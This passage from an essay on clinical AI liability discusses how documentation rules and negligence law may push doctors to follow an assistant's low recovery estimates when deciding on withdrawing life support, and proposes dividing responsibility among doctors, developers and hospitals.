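Liability can also push doctors towards the error that nobody sees. If the assistant estimates a 0.5% chance of recovery, a doctor who continues support against its advice may have to defend a visible bad result, such as months of severe disability, while one who withdraws support will never face evidence that the patient would have woken. The policy adds to this pressure by requiring doctors to document departures from the advice but only to be prepared to explain agreement. Boards could reduce the pressure by requiring a written reason in both cases.

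Lawsuits are unlikely to correct the imbalance. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family has to show that the patient would probably have recovered. If the patient had a 20% chance, the claim would fail, even though withdrawing support from a hundred such patients would prevent about 20 recoveries. Some US states allow claims for a lost chance, but the family would still need a credible estimate of that chance, and the assistant's low estimate might be the main evidence against them.

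It seems fairer to divide responsibility by what each party controls. The doctor would be responsible for recording an independent judgement, waiting long enough, combining the tests and finding out what the patient wanted. The developer would be responsible for how it built the training labels and what it told users about them, and the hospital for staffing, audits and practice without the assistant. The federation's policy already assigns some of these duties, saying that hospitals should give physicians performance reports and review their tools regularly, and that developers should build tools that boards can audit. A board or court could check most of these duties from the records, without knowing what would otherwise have happened to the patient.
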